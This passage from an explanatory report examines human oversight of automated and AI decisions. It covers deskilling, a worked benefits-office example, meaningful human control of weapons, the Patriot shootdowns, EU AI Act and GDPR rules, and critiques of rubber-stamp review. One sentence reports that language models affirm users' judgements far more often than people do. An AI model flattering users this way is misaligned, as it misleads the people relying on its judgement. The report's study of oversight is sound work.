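The simplest measure is to schedule some work without the tool, which means losing whatever the tool would have contributed. Going by the Norwegian figures, if less experienced doctors did 100 colonoscopies without AI, they would find a sizeable polyp in about eight fewer patients. Experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the tool, so they could practise without it with little harm to patients. Nobody has tested whether such practice prevents a decline, and in Poland detection fell even though doctors did nearly half their work unaided. Organisations may also need to check how people work without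 the tool.

Simulator drills put no patients or passengers at risk and can include faults that staff might not meet in years of ordinary work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 analysis in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But the drills need variety. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who had trained to deal with puzzling instruments did no better than the others, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures. Drills also use instructors' time and take staff away from their usual work.

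Rotation moves people between jobs with more and less automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest having long-haul pilots also fly short-haul routes, where they would land more often. The link they found between recent practice and performance supports this suggestion, but they didn't test rotation itself. An airline would have to keep some pilots qualified on two types of aircraft.

Regular tests show whether people can still do the work. Licensed reactor operators in the United States take an operating test every year. They must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to full duty. By contrast, after the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, a government auditor found in 2016 that the agency was poorly equipped to determine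 how often they did.

Even a test with 100 errors and 100 correct items will miss a small decline from one test to the next. Staff may also worry that managers will use the results to judge their performance, so an organisation should decide beforehand who can see them.

A more demanding proposal would require an institution to prove it can run for 72 hours without AI. The institution would decide in advance what triggers the switch to manual operation and who may order it. It would then measure how long staff take to regain safe control, how many errors they make, and how many of them have taken part in such a drill before. Afterwards, the AI would at first only advise, while people kept running the system and compared its recommendations with their own decisions.

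A 72-hour drill without the tool would test staffing, procedures and skill together, but there are no published results from such a drill. It could also create a large backlog. The invented office with too few readers would need weeks to clear one, and could instead rehearse with one team or with old cases. The 72-hour length is somewhat arbitrary. A sensible length is the time the institution would need to repair the tool or bring in outside help, which may range from a day to a month depending on the institution.

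### Skills that people can give up

Not every skill is worth this effort to preserve. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe some of the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably finds polyps, doctors can spend less effort scanning each image and more on reaching hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They compare this with calculators and autopilots, and consider the change unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs for times when the tool is missing or wrong.

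An organisation can ask, for each skill, whether any fallback plan depends on it. If the work can safely wait until the tool returns, or an independent second tool can take over, people may not need the skill. But some dependence is easy to miss. A plan to bring in outside experts works only if someone else has kept up the skill. A plan to have senior engineers check an agent's code depends on the junior work that prepares people for that role, unless other training replaces it.

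None of the 16 pilots in the simulator study ever practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. Pilots can probably do without that skill if their airline's plan for a failed flight computer is to have air traffic controllers guide the aircraft. But if the plan is for the crew to navigate by beacon, the airline has to give them regular practice or change the plan.

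## Reasons to keep a decision human that do not rest on accuracy

People catch some of a machine's mistakes, have information that it lacks, and take over when it fails. These reasons for involving people get weaker as machines improve. Other reasons would still apply if the machine made fewer mistakes than people, but acting on them would mean accepting errors that the machine would have avoided.

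Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 disability claims a year. Its caseworkers get 8 percent wrong, and a machine would get 4 percent wrong. Keeping the caseworkers means 400 more wrong decisions a year, and some of the people affected will lose money they need for rent. Their interests count, so an argument for keeping the caseworkers should be one the office could reasonably give them.

### Someone to answer for the decision

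When a decision harms someone, people want a person to explain it, admit any fault and accept the consequences. A machine can produce an apology, but it cannot accept the consequences because it has nothing to lose.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example from Afghanistan, where Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. The Rangers fired at the wrong place, and two of them were hurt. Ramos immediately accepted responsibility for the order.

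That was honourable, but it did not protect the two Rangers. Ramos thinks an AI system might have changed the outcome by pointing out contradictions between the reports.

Answerability also doesn't require a person to make every decision. The head of the benefits office could choose the machine, publish its error rate and resign if the machine did much worse than promised. Claimants would then have someone to hold responsible, without the 400 extra errors. The need for answerability supports having a caseworker decide every claim only if nobody higher up would really accept the blame.

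### Reasons and a chance to contest them

People also want to know why a decision went against them and to be able to challenge it. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that work on human oversight focuses on the professional who uses the AI and neglects the person subject to the decision. A caseworker might be satisfied with a machine's output while the claimant has no way to question it.

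For example, the machine might estimate a claimant's needs from past medical spending. Someone who couldn't afford to see a doctor would then appear healthy. The claimant can point out this mistake if the office explains how the estimate was made, but not if they see only a score.

Caseworkers can be as hard to question as machines. A caseworker who refuses a claim because of a bad first impression may write down a more respectable reason afterwards. A machine that applies written rules can at least list the rules it used. An office could also let the machine decide first and have a person hear appeals.

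Appeals help only the people who make them, whether a caseworker or a machine decides first. Suppose half of all errors are wrongful refusals, 400 by caseworkers and 200 by the machine, and a quarter of those claimants appeal and win. That leaves 300 people without money they should have if caseworkers decide, and 150 if the machine does. Even if nobody appealed against the machine, the number would be only 200. The case for a human first decision must therefore rest on something besides results, such as the respect shown by hearing someone out. Many people value that, but the office could offer a hearing to everyone who wants one.

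### Choices that set values

Some questions have no correct answer for a machine to find. One is whether the few cancers that German radiologists found among the tagged examinations justified the many needless recalls. Someone has to make that judgement before anyone can say which policy is better.

Designers often make such judgements without saying so. Ji notes that AI systems can turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score. Choosing medical spending as the measure of need is partly a decision about who deserves help, even if an engineer chose it because the data were easy to get.

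This is a good reason for people to set the machine's targets, and for those people to be accountable to the public. It is a weaker reason for people to decide each claim, because two claimants in the same circumstances may get different answers if every caseworker applies their own values.

Personal choices are different, such as a patient's choice between a treatment that offers a longer life and one that allows a more active life. A machine could predict which choice similar patients were happier with, but Ji argues that some experiences change what a person values, so a prediction can't settle the matter. The decision should stay with the patient rather than pass to the doctor. The objection about avoidable errors is also weaker here, because the patient who accepts worse odds lives with the result.

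### Mercy and exceptions

A caseworker can accept a form that arrived two days late because the claimant was at a funeral. No rule-maker can list every such reason in advance, but a person can recognise a good one that the rules leave out.

But discretion also lets people be lenient towards those who resemble them or who argue well. An applicant who misses out because a caseworker favoured someone else has a fair complaint. Consistent treatment has moral value too, and a machine can provide it more easily.

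The office could keep much of the benefit by allowing discretion only in the claimant's favour. The machine would approve claims by itself, and a person would review every proposed refusal and could waive a requirement. A biased reviewer could still favour some claimants over others, but couldn't leave anyone worse off than the machine's decision would have. This works less well for parole, where mercy towards a prisoner may put someone else at risk.

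### The same error everywhere

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. If 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten, they receive about 1,000 wrongful rejections in total, but almost certainly nobody is rejected by all ten. Now suppose all ten buy the same software, which wrongly rejects only 5 percent but makes the same mistakes for every employer. The number of wrongful rejections falls to 500, but they all go to the same 50 people, who can't get a job at any of the ten.

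A system with a lower error rate can therefore do more harm if its errors fall repeatedly on the same people. In practice, the contrast between software and recruiters is less sharp, because recruiters share prejudices and their mistakes are not independent. A shared software fault, if discovered, may also be easier to correct than the habits of thousands of recruiters.

Employers could also remedy this without relying on human judgment, by using several different programs or by giving some randomly chosen rejected applicants a second chance. The example supports variety in decision-making, and people are one source of it.

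### Authority that is hard to take back

An organisation that hands a decision to a machine may struggle to take it back. Its experienced staff leave, newcomers never learn the work, and other departments come to depend on the machine's speed. The supplier may also gain power over the organisation, a concern the US government has about its own AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable the AI systems that Americans depend on for their missions, or materially change them without the government's approval.

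Waiting also does harm, because the benefits office makes 400 avoidable errors each year it delays. If the machine keeps outperforming caseworkers, the office may never want the authority back. As a compromise, the office could leave a randomly chosen tenth of claims with caseworkers. This would add about 40 errors a year, but it would keep some staff in practice and allow a running comparison between people and the machine. The office could also give the machine authority for two years at a time, so that continuing would require a new decision.

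### Meaningful human control

Most of these arguments support human control of a system without requiring a person to decide every case. Campaigners and diplomats discussing autonomous weapons called for "meaningful human control" without a detailed account of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone affected by a powerful drug may fail the first requirement, and someone brainwashed fails the second.

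Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these requirements into two conditions for machines. The **tracking condition** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because children were near the target, the system must detect the children and call off the attack.

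Good results in familiar settings don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The **tracing condition** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition and there is a responsibility gap.

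Having a person approve each action is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting either condition. Meeting both doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can do so. The conditions also don't specify whose reasons a system should track. In the benefits office, the legislature may want strict rules, the manager low costs and the claimant a sympathetic hearing, so somebody has to decide whose reasons count before anyone can test whether the system tracks them.

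### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what an individual overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They give four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what they can do and what would follow.
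- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is morally responsible and has the right intentions. All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the task.

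Consider a reviewer at the benefits office who has ten seconds to confirm or reverse each refusal.

| Condition | The reviewer with ten seconds per case |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Can press "reverse", but this is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option if the office ignores it |
| Epistemic access | Can read about 40 words, probably from a summary that the machine wrote |
| Self-control | Has to stay attentive through 360 cases an hour |
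| Fitting intentions | May want to be fair, but has a quota that rewards speed |
| Tracking | If the machine ignores a good reason for a late form, the reviewer has no time to find it |
| Tracing | Expects to take the blame but doesn't know the machine's weaknesses, while its engineers know them but rely on the reviewer |

Ten seconds is sometimes long enough. German radiologists spent only slightly longer on a typical tagged examination and still caught some cancers. But they had years of training and could see the whole image, while a disability claim may run to dozens of pages.

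Requiring reviewers to justify each reversal could make matters worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability may make people more careful but may also discourage them from overriding a machine if they fear they won't have a good explanation. Under a ten-second quota, confirming the refusal is much easier than writing a report.

In the same staff time, reviewers could spend five minutes on one refusal in 30. They would have a reasonable chance of understanding those cases and noticing patterns in the machine's errors. The other 29 claimants would get no human review, but they would lose only a ten-second glance. The office should tell them that no person reviewed their refusal and give them a proper way to appeal.

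### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The ten-second reviewer is in this position, because if a newspaper reports a cruel refusal, the office can say that a member of staff approved it.

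Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility but no ability to prevent harm. Overseers may notice this lack of control themselves. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than overseers who had one. The experiment measured how overseers saw their own role, which may differ from how much a court or the public would blame them.

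A person in the crumple zone may be partly at fault. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was not watching the road, but Uber's design and poor supervision also contributed to the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's idea explains why this result is troubling, even to someone who thinks the operator deserved punishment. The company had far more control over the risks, but only the operator was held criminally responsible.

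### Human judgement over the use of force

Weapons are a hard case because both wrong and slow decisions can kill people. Some people hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes. This view is hard to defend when civilians die who would have survived if an army had used a more accurate machine.

Ramos would let autonomous weapons operate in places such as the open ocean but not in close ground combat, because they can't tell whether a child by the road is playing or planting a bomb. This is mainly an argument about accuracy, so it would weaken if machines learned to make such distinctions.

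Senator Ruben Gallego worries that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill, and so to go to war. If an army cuts its rate of mistaken attacks from 10 to 5 percent but carries out 300 attacks instead of 100, its mistakes rise from 10 to 15. A human decision can be valuable partly because it is slow and unpleasant to make. But an army defending a city may need to act quickly, and delays can also lead to deaths.

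The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department last revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the ambiguities of the 2012 version. The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported.

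President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. Meanwhile, it was setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

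A Pentagon official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That goes further than the directive's phrase "appropriate levels", which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's own categories include autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous and supervised ones. The official also said that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. This satisfies the tracing condition only if the people in the chain of command also understand the system.

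A Senate committee's draft defence bill is more specific. It would require ways to intervene or stop a weapon, adequate monitoring data for its controllers, and records of how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These features would help provide the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues describe, but they would not by themselves give an operator enough time to use them.

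### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Two accidents early in the Iraq war show why time and information matter. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were defending themselves.

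On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the system had detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers readied, not realising that the system was in automatic mode and would then fire by itself.

In the first case a person was in the loop, and the crew had causal power because they could have held their fire. But what they knew came largely from the system that had made the mistake, and if the missile had been real, they could have died waiting for better information. NOTUS describes a similar weakness in the war with Iran, when US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their reportedly outdated data labelled a military facility. A person who approves a strike using the same data is unlikely to catch such an error.

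Commanders had more time before either accident to consider how often the software misidentified aircraft and whether automatic fire made sense when the sky was full of friendly planes. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that with some 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, even very rare failures could bring down friendly aircraft. It also found that exercises had repeatedly exposed problems with identifying friendly aircraft. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with the people who knew of these problems and deployed the system anyway.

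Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a disagreement about whether earlier decisions like these can be enough. Some scholars want a person to start each attack. Others think commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before using an autonomous weapon. The Patriot cases partly support the second view, since the best opportunity for judgement came earlier. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a procedure is worth little if commanders can't properly assess the weapon's limits, the likely presence of civilians and the risk of enemy interference.

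### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not binding and included no means of verification. The Senate committee's draft would write a similar rule into US law by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. However, the draft leaves out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association.

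Neither rule prevents AI from shaping what a leader believes. A president who learns of an incoming attack may have only minutes to respond. If one AI system detects the attack and another recommends a reply, the president has final authority but may know little more than the ten-second reviewer. Meaningful control would also require independent warning systems and officers who understand how each system can fail.

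The best-known argument for keeping a decision human comes from a 1983 incident in which Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. His decision shows that a person can catch a disastrous error, but a later machine might have made the same inference.

Nobody can measure how accurately a machine would make decisions in a nuclear crisis, and that is a reason to keep those decisions human that doesn't depend on Petrov's skill. A hospital can compare a diagnostic tool with physicians over thousands of patients, but there haven't been thousands of nuclear crises with known right answers. Simulations can't substitute for real cases because their designers have to assume how the other side would behave.

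A country with missile submarines at sea can already retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it loses relatively little by waiting for a person to decide. Nobody can recall a missile launched by mistake. For such a country, these facts weaken the case for automatic retaliation, which some strategists say could prevent war because an enemy would gain nothing by killing a country's leaders before they could respond.

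## What the law requires of human oversight

Binding laws require human involvement in some automated civilian decisions. The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build high-risk AI systems and how organisations supervise them. Data protection law gives rights to people affected by automated decisions, and some American states reserve certain decisions for doctors. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch, so their effect depends largely on how organisations carry them out.

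### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software for scoring exams, sorting job applications and rating people's credit. A system that decided disability claims for a public benefits office would also qualify. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

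The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the human oversight rules in five paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both.

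Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. The examples imagine a reviewer in the benefits office.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it underrates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, and notice if refusals suddenly double |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that reviewers tend to accept its refusals |
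| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 is a probability or a ranking |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a claim that it refused |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Switch it off and pass new claims to caseworkers |

These clauses cover much of what an overseer needs, but clause (b) is weak because it requires only awareness of automation bias. The students in Skitka's flight simulation followed a faulty aid even though they knew it could be wrong. The clauses also don't mention time, and a reviewer with ten seconds per claim might have every ability in the table but be unable to use them.

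Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. If each wrongly accepts 30 percent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 9 percent. If the second person sees the first one's answer, or the same lookalikes fool them both, the share could be close to 30 percent.

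The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. When police use such a system on recorded footage, they still may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on its output.

### The deployer's duties

Even when a provider builds in an override, only the deployer can give someone the time and authority to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental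 rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

"Support" could include enough time per case, but the article doesn't define it and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. In practice, many teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. A chart identifies the overseer but doesn't show whether they have ever reversed a decision, or what happened to them when they did. The logs could help show whether overseers have reversed decisions if the deployer also records what they decided.

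### A later start and unfinished standards

Neither article's high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records that regulation as entering into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

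One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means and defend its answer. The European Commission requested the standards in 2023, but the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They then adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). By 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management.

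The human oversight standard is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, released this version in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and its contents suggest that it goes further than Article 14 in some respects. It has sections on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on cases where a person can't intervene in real time. For biometric matches, it covers how to keep the two reviewers independent. It also has a section on testing for automation bias, which could turn a duty to be aware of the bias into a duty to measure it.

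The Commission had proposed linking the delay to the readiness of the standards, but the final law sets fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that they only give the EU more time. The extra 16 months could still help oversight if organisations used them to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

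### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers simple software as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. One example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

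An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A human therefore reviews the decision only after it is made, and only if the person asks.

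Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This is meant to stop organisations from avoiding the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on each one.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A dispute over a loan tested the scope of Article 22. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

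The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

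The court thus looked at who influenced the outcome as well as who had formal authority. This makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the law by placing a person at the end of an automated process. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It is unclear whether the score would still count as the decision if loan officers approved 40 of every 100 applicants with low scores.

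The ruling concerned two separate companies, but the same reasoning might apply to a reviewer in the benefits office who confirms nearly every refusal. A regulator could not decide this from a high rate of agreement alone and would also need the results of a test with seeded errors.

### A proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, dropped the change from their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

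Their second draft, in April 2026, made a narrower change. An explanatory note, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. An organisation could treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. For example, a bank with plenty of loan officers could automate its loan refusals, as long as it offered human intervention to applicants who asked.

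EU member states settled their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Article 22 has therefore not yet changed.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

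Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

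The new rules, in force since February 2026, put the test of a real human role into the statute. But they also relax the prohibition, so organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. A British disability benefits office would therefore need a specific legal basis to automate its refusals, while a lender that used only financial records would have more freedom.

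It is unclear whether the ten-second reviewer's involvement is meaningful under the test. The reviewer can reverse the machine's decision, which counts in the office's favour, but can hardly form an independent view in that time. If a court found the involvement meaningless, the office would have to treat the decisions as automated and give claimants the safeguards, which would probably help them more than the ten-second review did.

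### American rules on health insurance

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states regulate particular decisions. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on those grounds, and they must first consider the patient's history, circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. The law leaves out many people whose employers fund their health plans directly, because federal law largely governs those plans.

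California's rule treats approvals and refusals differently, since software can still speed up approvals. That makes sense if wrongly refusing care is worse than wrongly paying for it. But the rule sets no minimum time for a review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a simple matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time. A law that required only a doctor's signature would not have prevented such quick refusals. California's requirement to consider the individual patient is therefore crucial, and regulators need records that show whether doctors comply.

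Arizona has tried to address the quality of the review more directly. Since July 2026, a medical director there must personally review each refusal based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. In principle this rules out rubber-stamping, but an inspector would still have to determine whether a doctor who agreed with the software had actually reviewed the file.

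### Green's critique

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks such laws are based on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

Green argues that people can't do what the policies assume. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix this. Green also argues that an ineffective check can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty tool seem acceptable. For example, an agency that could not defend letting an algorithm decide who gets benefits can say that the algorithm only advises a caseworker. The caseworker then becomes a moral crumple zone, because the agency and the supplier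 can blame them when something goes wrong.

Experiments support the first step quite well, except on tasks that people did better than the machine. The second step is harder to test because nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected a tool if the law had not let them add a human reviewer. The step is still plausible, since legislators often cite the human check as a reason to allow a tool.

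Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this approach promising.

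In the benefits office, this would mean a trial with deliberately planted errors before the machine decided any real claims. If reviewers caught only 14 percent of its wrongful refusals, the same rate at which testers caught dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the office could not present the reviewers as its main safeguard. It would have to redesign the review, choose a better machine or drop the plan.

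### Replies to Green

The law has no agreed test for effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An agency can still measure how often overseers catch errors and how often they override correct outputs without a perfect definition, and legislators can decide what rates are acceptable for a given decision.

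The evidence can also go out of date as the machine improves or reviewers lose their skills, so the agency would have to repeat the test after deployment. Approval takes time too, and in the meantime people may suffer from mistakes that the machine would have avoided. Green's remedy is easier to justify for decisions that can ruin someone's life than for a tool that routes letters to the right department.

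Another reply is that human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. A claimant who contests a refusal can bring new evidence, and an official who hears the appeal is in a better position than one who glances at a score. Green's critique is strongest against routine review by someone who has only the information the machine used, and weaker against the rights in Article 22, although these help only the people who use them.

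Another objection is that Green and the AI Act's drafters focus too narrowly on the individual overseer. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on relationships between people. Professionals develop their judgement partly by consulting and disagreeing with colleagues, and may do this less if a tool gives them a confident answer. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 percent more often than people did. Overseers also need to work with developers, who may not understand their workplace, and to listen to the people the decisions affect.

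The consensus conferences in German breast screening fit this account, since radiologists must discuss a suspicious image before they recall anyone. But Banks doesn't test whether better relationships raise the catch rate. Banks's theory also supports much of what Green wants. If oversight depends on the whole organisation, a regulator should examine the organisation, because a list of overseers' names will reveal little about it.

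Overseers may also be penalised for doing what the law requires. McClune's opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026) argues that the Act requires someone who can override the system, but that AI systems penalise that person. The model determines which corrections count as normal, and a user whose correction goes wrong can only start over. Workplace targets could have a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer must finish 40 claims a day and each reversal takes an extra hour to document. Two reversals take up a quarter of an eight-hour day, so a reviewer who does the job properly will miss the target. Article 26 requires the organisation to give this person authority and support, and a regulator could ask to see how the organisation adjusts the target.

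### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an entire government can fail to stop an automated system. The government used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to look for welfare recipients who had been overpaid because they had under-reported their earnings. It used only data matching and simple arithmetic, with no AI. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

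Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a total for the year. When the two did not match, a compliance officer used to investigate, getting payslips from the employer if necessary. Robodebt removed this step. The system sent people a letter asking them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, it divided their annual income equally among the 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

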